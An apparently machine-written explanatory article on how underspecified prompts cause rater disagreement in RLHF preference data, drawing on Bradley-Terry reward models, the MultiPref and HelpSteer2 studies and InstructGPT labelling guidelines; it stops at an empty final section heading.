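# Underspecified tasks as a source of disagreement in human feedback for language models

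## How an unclear prompt leads raters to different choices

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of text teaches it to continue documents, which is a different skill from answering a question well, so developers train it further. One of the most common methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

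Raters, the people who make these comparisons, often disagree. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake or their tastes differ, and sometimes the prompt's author left out something important and raters filled the gap with different guesses. Standard training methods treat this last kind of disagreement as random error, even though every rater may have judged sensibly.

### From comparisons to a trained model

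The method uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater thought better. Developers collect these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

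To collect a pair, developers usually have the model in training, or a closely related one, write two responses to a prompt. A rater reads both and marks a point on a scale. A common scale has five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Before training, Anthropic, like others, reduced each rating to a binary label that marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. This step discards how strongly the rater felt and any doubt about what the prompt meant. The label is also only relative, since both responses may be wrong and the chosen one just less so.

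Whether the rater wrote the prompt matters a good deal. In Anthropic's early interface, raters held the conversations with the model themselves, so they knew what their questions were for. Other projects give raters prompts that someone else wrote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two such datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which take most of their prompts from real users' conversations. The hired raters have only the prompt's wording to go on and can't ask the user what it meant. Lambert treats it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the responses. One reason to separate the jobs is that people may reward a model for flattering their own views.

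Once the labels are in, developers fit a reward model to them. A reward model is usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number, a score, for a given prompt and response. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, the Bradley-Terry model gives

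P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, the training program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the choice the rater made on each labelled pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large for a confident wrong prediction and close to zero for a confident right one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss over the dataset. Suppose that 60% of the labels on some pair favour A. If the model is free to fit that pair exactly, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.6, which means A's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B's.

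In the final stage, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from moving too far from its starting point. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the pairs, using the same formula.) No rater takes part in this stage, so the raters' assumptions about a prompt reach the language model only through the score, and even a lead of 0.41 points shifts the model toward A. *Lecture 8*, which Lambert wrote to accompany the textbook, lists what a single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the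 rater used.

Researchers who measure how well raters agree need to account for chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates this with two people tossing fair coins, who will agree half the time, so 50% agreement on a two-way choice is no better than chance. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which equals (po − pe) / (1 − pe), where po is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pe is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level.

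*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 65% between human raters choosing the better of two answers. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.3, which is low for a task that looks so simple. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Pitis and colleagues quote an early RLHF project whose own researchers found it hard to label consistently.

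### A prompt as a partial statement of intent

Pitis and colleagues offer a small formal model of what goes on when someone labels a pair. It starts with a user who has an intent, i, meaning what the user actually wants. The user writes a prompt, x. Different intents can lead to the same words, so the prompt is only a partial statement of the intent behind it. A rater later sees x but not i, infers an intent from the prompt, and chooses between responses y1 and y2 in the light of that inferred intent:

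P(y1 preferred to y2, given i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i, y1) − u(i, y2))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score replaced by a utility u(i, y), the value of response y to someone with intent i. The prompt does not appear in the formula. In this model, a response's value depends on what the person wanted, and the prompt matters only as evidence of that.

The probability of each intent given the prompt, p(i | x), depends on how likely each intent was to produce these words and how common each intent is to begin with. The model uses one such distribution for everybody. Real raters presumably have different ideas about who uses a language model and why, and a rater who works with databases all day will find some intents more natural than a rater who does not. A rater also doesn't have to settle on one intent. Pitis and colleagues think that most labelling involves several possible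 intents, which an ideal rater would weigh by their probabilities.

An underspecified prompt is compatible with several intents that call for different responses. Every prompt leaves something out, but most omissions are harmless because the same response would be better under every plausible intent. Omissions can make raters disagree when p(i | x) gives substantial weight to two intents that rank the responses in opposite order. Whether raters disagree therefore also depends on the responses. If both responses to a vague prompt reflect the same interpretation, raters may agree on which is better, and the labels won't show that the prompt was vague.

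Pitis and colleagues use a distinction drawn by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A value judgment is "basic" if the person who makes it means it to apply "under all conceivable circumstances", and "non-basic" otherwise. The judgment that one answer is better than another is rarely basic. The better answer may depend on the user's education for a technical question, on whether the user is a doctor for a medical one, and on where the user lives for one about etiquette. Even the preference for "Paris" over "Lyon" as the capital of France would reverse for a teacher collecting wrong options for a quiz. Pitis and colleagues suggest that many requests for a preference, perhaps most, ask for a non-basic judgment without stating the circumstances it depends on. The rater has to assume those circumstances, and a model trained on the label can learn the assumption without anyone noticing.

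Some pairs of responses are built so that the better one depends on why the user is asking. In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, while the other discusses sales and supply chains. The first is better for a student finishing a project in a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student entering a business competition, though both students could have typed exactly the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote these texts with the reversal in mind, so the example doesn't show how often reversals happen among real users.

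Experimental evidence from a simpler setting indicates that a gap in the instructions is enough to make competent people guess. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked people to sort sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" into two classes, X and Y. That sentence mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and either feature could decide the class. Participants saw two labelled examples that fitted both rules, then classified another sentence. They made no errors on five of the six tasks when the instruction named the relevant feature, but were right about half the time when it didn't.

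The exception was a task where the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation ("may not be in the film studio"). Participants got every answer right without being told the rule. The instruction was just as incomplete, but participants apparently guessed the same rule. An incomplete prompt therefore leads raters to disagree only where their default assumptions differ.

Tamkin and colleagues also distinguish an ambiguous task from a clear task with an ambiguous input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear (say whose phone it is), but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. With an underspecified prompt, the task itself is unclear. In their experiment, the researchers had chosen the intended rule, so they could mark answers against it. This isn't possible with a typical preference dataset because nobody recorded the intent.

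### One prompt, two readings

One prompt in HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, is, in full, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a widely used database program, and a server is a running copy of it that takes commands and returns data. Three to five raters scored each response for overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred each rater's preference from the difference between that rater's scores for the two responses.

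The first response speaks as the server and describes itself as robust, scalable and built to perform well. The second agrees to pretend, prints "postgres=#", and asks what to do next. A terminal shows that text when PostgreSQL is waiting for a command.

If the user wanted a first-person description, perhaps for a lesson on what database servers do, the first response provides it, while the second offers only a line of punctuation and a question. But the user may have wanted a simulation, in which they would type database commands and the model would reply with the output a real server would give. People do use language models this way, for practice or for fun. In that case, the first response only describes the server, while the second is at least ready for a command, although a real server would never ask "Now what?" The six-word prompt doesn't decisively favour either reading, since "pretend"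 fits both.

Suppose the first response is worth 2 points more than the second to a user who wants a description, and 2 points less to a user who wants a simulation. Under the intent model, a rater who assumes the user wants a description picks the first response 88% of the time, and a rater who assumes the user wants a simulation picks it 12% of the time. As the gap grows, these figures approach 100% and 0%, and the choice depends almost entirely on how the rater interprets the prompt.

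In that limiting case, if 60% of raters assume a description and 40% a simulation, two randomly chosen raters both assume a description with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both assume a simulation with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They therefore agree 52% of the time and disagree 48% of the time, though neither has misjudged anything. With the milder 2-point gap, they disagree 49% of the time, because slight randomness in each choice adds to the effect of their different readings.

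Disagreement falls off slowly as one reading becomes dominant, and it shows up more often the more raters a project hires per pair:

| Share of raters taking each reading | Two raters disagree | Three raters are not unanimous | Five raters are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 60 / 40 | 48% | 72% | 91% |
| 70 / 30 | 42% | 63% | 83% |
| 80 / 20 | 32% | 48% | 67% |
| 90 / 10 | 18% | 27% | 41% |

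Even a reading that only one rater in ten adopts will leave a mark on two fifths of the pairs that five people label.

Kappa looks even worse. If a dataset consisted entirely of 60/40 prompts, and the more popular response was A as often as B, observed agreement would be 52%, chance agreement 50%, and kappa 0.04. Anyone who took kappa as a measure of the raters' care would conclude that they had been guessing. The 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues cite could arise if every prompt split its raters about 77 to 23, or if raters were unanimous on 30% of prompts and evenly divided on the other 70%. An average agreement rate therefore cannot show whether disagreement is spread across all prompts or concentrated in some of them, or what causes it.

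### Unclear prompts, differing tastes and mistakes

Underspecification is one of several causes of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found it in roughly a fifth of the disagreements they classified. They counted a task as underspecified when the two responses addressed distinct and valid interpretations of it, as the PostgreSQL pair clearly does.

Another prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses are nonsense verse about cooking beans, one beginning in a "mumbling pot" and the other in a "kitchen-bramble". The task is clear and both responses complete it, so a rater's preference for one of them is a matter of taste.

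Raters can also disagree about a response that contains a mistake. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. A rater who knows number theory will mark the response down, while one who does not may find it fluent and plausible. Zhang and colleagues add that raters can also notice the same error and differ over how much it matters.

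These cases can be distinguished by what would end the disagreement. One more sentence from the user would settle it for the PostgreSQL prompt, and pointing out the error would settle it for the number theory prompt. For the Jabberwocky recipe, raters could still disagree after a long discussion.

Unclear prompts are harder to distinguish from differences in taste than these examples suggest. In one MultiPref prompt, a user who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asked for an explanation. The two responses assume different levels of background knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues classify the resulting disagreement as one of response style, specifically complexity. Pitis and colleagues, however, give the user's education as a standard example of missing context, which would make the same prompt underspecified. Their formal model is closer to this second view, since utility in it depends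 on the intent and the response, with no separate term for the rater. The model therefore has to treat a rater's taste as either part of the intent or randomness.

Pitis and colleagues observe that one could remove all disagreement by adding a sentence of context that names the preferred response. If such a sentence counted as missing information, every disagreement could be attributed to an underspecified prompt. The term "underspecified" is therefore useful only for information that the prompt's author plausibly had and could have given, such as a purpose or a level of knowledge. Counts of underspecified prompts will vary with how strictly the person counting applies this limit.

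The labels don't show why raters disagreed. Suppose raters split 60/40 on each of the three prompts. They disagree about what the PostgreSQL prompt means and about which response to the beans prompt sounds better, and on the generator prompt some know more number theory than others. A reward model flexible enough to fit these proportions would score the more popular response 0.41 points higher in all three cases. Yet a developer should want it to score the correct response to the number theory prompt far above the other, while a large lead for either response to the PostgreSQL prompt would rest on a guess about what the user meant.

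Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this point for labels that don't record who made each choice or whether the rater would have preferred not to choose. An even split in such labels fits three explanations equally well: every rater picks at random, half the raters always pick A and the other half always pick B, or nobody has a preference but the form makes them choose. For any two of these cases, any test that tries to tell them apart from the labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

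An unclear prompt can cause more than one pattern of disagreement. Raters who each settle on a reading and stick to it split into two stable groups, as they would over a matter of taste. Raters who notice that they cannot tell what the user meant, and have no option to say so, may pick either response, and the dataset records their choice as a preference.

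## What disagreement in real preference data consists of

Labels alone can't show why raters disagreed, so someone has to read the prompts and responses and judge. Zhang and colleagues did this for samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and traced a fifth of strong disagreements to an underspecified prompt. That is roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Both percentages are based on small samples and a narrow definition of underspecification. The share could be several times larger if it also included disagreements that depend on needs the user didn't state.

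### Two datasets with every rater's answer

Earlier public preference datasets gave one label per pair, because either only one person had judged it or the developers had merged several judgments. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with help from the datasets' creators.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four people judged each pair. The raters came from a pool of 189 on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each rater either declared a tie or picked the better response and marked it as significantly or slightly better.

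HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and a much larger pool of raters, roughly 1,000 people in the United States. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that more than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, which the raters weren't qualified to judge, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Three people scored each response, and two more were added if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

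About 29% of the samples come from longer conversations, and the way the team prepared these may have made some prompts harder to understand. To avoid licensing problems, the team discarded ChatGPT's replies and had another model write new ones, so users' follow-up messages responded to text that the raters never saw.

Zhang and colleagues identified diverging preferences by selecting the pairs on which raters preferred opposite responses, then excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a 1-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. These criteria left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

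There is some evidence that slight preferences are less reliable than strong ones. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and the pairs all concerned how a chatbot should use its memory of the user. Still, if people didn't repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after three days, some of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 probably include judgments that the same rater would not have repeated.

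In many of the disagreements, raters on both sides have strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues set aside 500 MultiPref pairs for testing. Of these, 178 were diverging, and in 74 of those each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The corresponding numbers for 576 HelpSteer2 pairs are 147 and 69. In the MultiPref set, diverging pairs outnumbered the 127 pairs on which a majority chose one response and nobody chose the other.

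Agreement across the full datasets is low as well. The measure here is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts a disagreement by the square of the distance between two answers. On MultiPref's five-step scale, two raters who significantly prefer opposite responses add 16 times as much disagreement as two raters who are one step apart. The formula is

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

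Chance-corrected agreement between raters is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters therefore disagreed 73% as much in MultiPref, and 61% as much in HelpSteer2, as they would have if their answers had been unrelated.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure for HelpSteer2, a weighted kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness. Part of the gap arises because their figure measures agreement on the score of a single response, while the 0.389 measures agreement on the difference between two scores. Raters who agree that both responses are decent can still disagree about which is better. The rest comes from cleaning the annotations, which initially had a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. The team clarified the guidelines, dropped raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest annotations for each sample. They also removed the roughly 10% of samples on which raters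 were still too far apart, but Zhang and colleagues put these back.

One of the clarified guidelines covered how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. A shared rule for such prompts will raise agreement even if it doesn't match what the users wanted, so a high kappa in a cleaned dataset is weak evidence that its prompts were clear.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes using 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. They could assign several causes to a pair.

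| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings, and how to arrange them | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
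| | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | How cautious to be about a risky subject | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | Whether the model can do what the user asks | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| | Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and faulty output | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

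The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes of disagreement. For example, a vague prompt and a difference in length may both contribute to the same disagreement. The datasets probably differ so much on safety and refusals because some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic collection on harmful requests.

Coders found errors in only 14% of the diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. This is the basis for the study's main claim that most disagreement is not noise.

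But the coders could only see errors in the responses, and none of the ten categories covers a rater who misread a response, lost patience or clicked at random. If one response is long and the other short, a careless click will look like a dispute about verbosity, and if the prompt is vague, it will look like a dispute about what the prompt meant. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and lists inconsistency among the annotator factors. It cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

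Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some raters have no preference at all and answer only because the form requires it. They also identify a cause missing from the table: raters may understand the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference. This is also a kind of underspecification, but it lies in the developers' instructions to raters, so better guidelines could fix it without any change to the user's prompt.

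The mix of causes also depends on which models wrote the responses. Most responses in HelpSteer2 came from Nvidia's own models from 2024 and earlier. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so errors would probably cause a smaller share of disagreements today. Unclear prompts might then cause a larger share, though newer models may also handle such prompts differently.

### How much weight the 20% and 22% can bear

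In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverge on 39% of pairs, and 20% of those pairs are underspecified, so 7.8% of all pairs are both diverging and underspecified. In HelpSteer2, the corresponding shares are 24% and 22%, which gives 5.3% of all pairs.

These figures come from a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether it was the 100 pairs they used to build the list or the 50 they coded afterwards. Fifty seems more likely, because each pair would then count for 2%, and the HelpSteer2 figures are all even numbers. MultiPref's are even too, except for the 5% under "comply vs. refuse", which is impossible with 50 pairs and may be a misprint.

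If the sample was 50 diverging pairs per dataset, unclear prompts account for 10 pairs in MultiPref (20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%) and 11 in HelpSteer2 (22%, with an interval of 13% to 35%). As a share of all pairs, these intervals are 4% to 13% in MultiPref and 3% to 8% in HelpSteer2. If the sample was 100 pairs per dataset, the intervals for diverging pairs narrow to 13–29% and 15–31%. Both sample sizes are too small to show whether unclear prompts cause a larger share of the disagreements in one dataset than in the other.

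These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling. The coders' judgments are another source of uncertainty, though they agreed moderately well on the causes. When a match required exactly the same set of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, set up to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is decent agreement for a list of ten causes that can occur together. The paper gives no separate figure for underspecification, however, and another team could plausibly have counted several pairs more or fewer out of 50.

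In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report a similar figure for WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used a reward model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts and judged 8 of them (16%) to be underspecified.

The 8% and 5% are best understood as the share of pairs on which an unclear prompt led to an open and fairly strong disagreement. None of the numbers above is the share of unclear prompts, because they leave out vague prompts where both responses happened to follow the same interpretation, where three or four raters happened to make the same guess, or where raters split but had only slight preferences.

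### A narrow and a broad definition

Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as underspecified only when the two responses interpret it differently. Pitis and colleagues lean toward a broader definition, under which a prompt is underspecified whenever it omits something about the user or their purpose that would change which response is better.

The choice matters because many disagreements that look like matters of style also depend on something the prompt left out. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace is better for a gift. The first response covers considerations such as style and personal preference in 356 words, while the second is a 53-word explanation that it depends on the person. The coders put this disagreement under verbosity, but the user never mentioned who the gift was for, or whether they wanted a quick answer or help thinking it over. Someone planning an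 anniversary present might welcome the longer response, which would be of little use to someone standing at a jeweller's counter.

A HelpSteer2 prompt asks for the difference between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot, two styles of a Chinese dish. One response compares them point by point, on spiciness, broth and dipping sauces. The other describes each style under its own heading. The first is more useful to a diner choosing between two restaurants, and the second to someone writing a separate note on each style, so a disagreement classed as one about format can depend on what the user needs the answer for.

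Zhang and colleagues define the complexity category as cases where the responses suit "individuals with different backgrounds and goals". Prompts tend to leave out the user's background and goals, so the definition already links this category to missing information.

A prompt can also be hard to read without being underspecified. In one MultiPref example, the user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" and one response said the expression was impossible to evaluate, while the other offered an interpretation. The spelling is odd, but the only sensible reading gives 20. The coders classed this as a disagreement about the model's capabilities, and the prompt would not count as underspecified under either definition.

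The broad definition also has a weakness, because some raters simply like lists, whatever the user's situation. A dispute over length or layout can reasonably count as underspecification only if a fact about that situation could plausibly settle it, without practically telling raters which response to choose, as a stated preference for about 50 words would in the necklace dispute. If raters were told instead that the user was at the counter, they would still have to work out which response suits someone there.

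The published figures don't show how the categories overlap, so they give only upper and lower limits for the broad count, the share of diverging pairs that involve underspecification, complexity, verbosity or format. In MultiPref, the share is at least 38%, the figure for verbosity alone, and at most 88%, the sum of the four. In HelpSteer2, the upper limit is 100%, and the lower limit is 46% if every pair has a cause, because the other six categories add up to 54%.

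| What counts as underspecified | MultiPref, diverging pairs | MultiPref, all pairs | HelpSteer2, diverging pairs | HelpSteer2, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the task (narrow) | 20% | 8% | 22% | 5% |
| The above, plus complexity | 20–30% | 8–12% | 22–32% | 5–8% |
| The above, plus verbosity and format (broad) | 38–88% | 15–34% | 46–100% | 11–24% |

The second row seems the easiest to defend. Users generally know how much they understand about a subject, so disputes over complexity meet the condition that the user could have supplied the missing information. In the third row, every dispute over length and layout is attributed to something the user left unsaid, which is surely too generous. Finding the true figure would require checking, for each pair, whether a plausible fact about the user would settle the disagreement.

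### Few ambiguous queries, many open ones

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined prompts without responses or raters. They drew 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test language models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They developed a list of query types by hand and had the language model GPT-4o label the queries, allowing more than one type per query.

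| Query type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible interpretation | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential for an answer | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Allows several detailed answers | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
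| Closed-ended | Calls for one short, specific answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |

Only 67 of the 3,580 queries are ambiguous in the strict sense that their words have two distinct meanings, both plausible. Many everyday words have several senses, but context nearly always makes clear which one is meant. For example, "transformer" can mean an electrical device or a type of neural network, but most people who ask about one add a few words that rule out the other.

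The labelling instructions also reduced the number of queries labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o had to treat incomplete queries as a separate type, so it labelled "best team in the league" incomplete, although the phrase could refer to any league. A model may also miss a second reading if it defaults to the most common one. Malaviya and colleagues had people check the follow-up questions, which came later in the process, but not these labels.

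By contrast, a query is open-ended if a good answer needs some detail and could take more than one form. Almost any request to explain, draft or recommend something qualifies, and people use chatbots for this kind of work. Everyone may understand such a request in the same way without knowing which of many acceptable answers would suit the user best.

The two studies are fairly consistent on this point. If three quarters of prompts allow several good answers, we would expect raters to disagree mostly about length, layout and level, as they do in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and only occasionally about what the user was asking for. Between 18% and 20% of the survey's queries are ambiguous or incomplete, depending on how much the two labels overlap, whereas an unclear task visibly divided the raters on only 5% to 8% of preference pairs. The comparison is rough because the prompts come from different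 collections, but we would expect a gap in this direction if two responses to a vague prompt are often based on the same interpretation.

Malaviya and colleagues also measured missing context, using something close to the broad definition. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether it would help to know more about the user or the purpose before answering. All three models answered yes for 1,881 of the queries, or 53%. The relevant context included the user's expertise and location, the intended audience, and the length, format and level of detail the user wanted. This scheme therefore counts verbosity, format and complexity as missing information.

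For these queries, the models wrote more than nine follow-up questions on average, such as whether a person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. People who reviewed the questions for 154 of the queries found about 76% of the questions important. The bar for "helpful" is low, since an answer to "What should I cook tonight?" can always benefit from more information. The 53% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how many queries need context. Malaviya and colleagues then tested with human raters whether supplying the context improves agreement.

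### Missing information and disagreement among physicians

Hindsight may have biased the coding of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The coders knew that raters had disagreed, and it is easy to find an ambiguity in a prompt after seeing two different responses to it. A stronger test would have one group judge whether each prompt lacks information, then check whether another group disagrees more about responses to the prompts that do.

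*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) breaks down disagreement among physicians in a medical dataset. In HealthBench, physicians read a response to a health question and decide whether it meets a given criterion. For 711 of the prompts, physicians had also agreed, in a separate process, on whether the prompt involved any uncertainty. They distinguished uncertainty that more information could remove, because the user left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

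Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases where the prompt involved no uncertainty, and in almost the same share, 13.4%, where the uncertainty was purely medical. They disagreed about twice as often, in 28.0% of cases, where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that missing information explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Variance explained measures how well one can predict individual cases, and prediction is poor here because physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information. The effect looks larger in the total number of disagreements. If physicians had disagreed on the 3,420 cases with missing information at the same 13.2% rate as on the clear ones, there would have been about 506 fewer disagreements, or 31% of the roughly 1,640 in this part of the data.

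This figure is in the same range as the 20% and 22% from the preference data, and it doesn't depend on anyone explaining a disagreement afterward. But it rests on the assumption that the missing information divided the physicians. The criteria may also have contributed, since of the seven groups of criteria in HealthBench, the group on whether a response seeks more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%. Judging one response against a criterion also differs from choosing between two responses.

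### The same pairs in a different format

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how much the task matters. In it, 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, with two people assigned to each pair. Each person judged the same material twice, at different times, once by scoring single responses from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two responses directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

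Overall agreement was about the same for single scores and comparisons, but the raters disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least 3 points apart, which happened for 9.8% of the single scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. Individual raters were not very consistent either. The preference implied by a person's two separate scores matched that person's direct choice 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% match between two different people's direct choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on the format and the raters.

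If so, we shouldn't assume that an underspecified prompt will divide raters wherever it appears. But the result is weaker evidence against the idea that unclear prompts cause disagreement than it looks. With two raters per item, many divisive pairs will look harmless in one of the rounds by chance. An unclear prompt should also matter more when raters compare two responses than when they score each one separately. A rater who sees only the first response to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" may accept that the user wanted a description and give it a 4. Shown only the second response, the same rater may accept that the user wanted a simulation and give that a 4 as well. The rater has to choose between the two readings only when comparing the responses directly.

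HelpSteer2 used a format between these two, in which raters scored each response separately but saw both in succession. This could be one reason why its share of diverging pairs is lower than MultiPref's, although MultiPref's fourth rater would raise its share in any case. One would also expect this format to produce fewer disputes over the meaning of the prompt. Such disputes were not rarer in the coded samples, where they accounted for 22% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 20% of MultiPref's, but each sample had only about ten of them, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

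## Inferring the likeliest intent and taking the majority label

In standard practice, raters who see an unclear prompt guess what its author most probably wanted and judge the responses on that basis. They skip prompts that are too unclear to guess at, and where they still disagree, developers take the majority label. This approach protects well against careless errors, and it makes sense for a model that has to answer at once. But the majority label is the same whether raters were unanimous or almost evenly split, and reward models are about as decisive in the second case as in the first.

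### Instructions for guessing

OpenAI wrote an early version of these rules for InstructGPT, which it made by training its GPT-3 language model on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors judged responses to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

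Under the more detailed instructions for the final evaluations, a helpful response answers the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and doesn't assume circumstances they never mentioned. For example, "football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. In borderline cases, raters should ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

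The football rule is more a policy about which reading raters should adopt than a guess about users' intent. OpenAI drew its early users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so some of the people who typed "football" probably meant the American game. The rule will make raters agree more often, but their agreement is then evidence of OpenAI's policy and not of what users wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters' guesses about intent could be wrong, since raters saw only the prompt and not the situation it came from. They also stopped asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use it.

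Skipping the least clear prompts produces no comparisons for them, so it also leaves the reward model without direct evidence about how to score responses to such prompts, which users will keep sending. Ouyang and colleagues also dropped ties before training the reward model, so if a rater couldn't tell what the user meant and marked two responses as equal, that judgment was not used in training.

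Most InstructGPT comparisons didn't involve a vote, because the team could afford only one rater for each. When several people judged the same responses, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought that more labels per comparison would help find the cases where raters disagree, but warned that the average preference may not be the right target in those cases. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's members might deserve extra weight.

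### Clearer tasks or cleaner data

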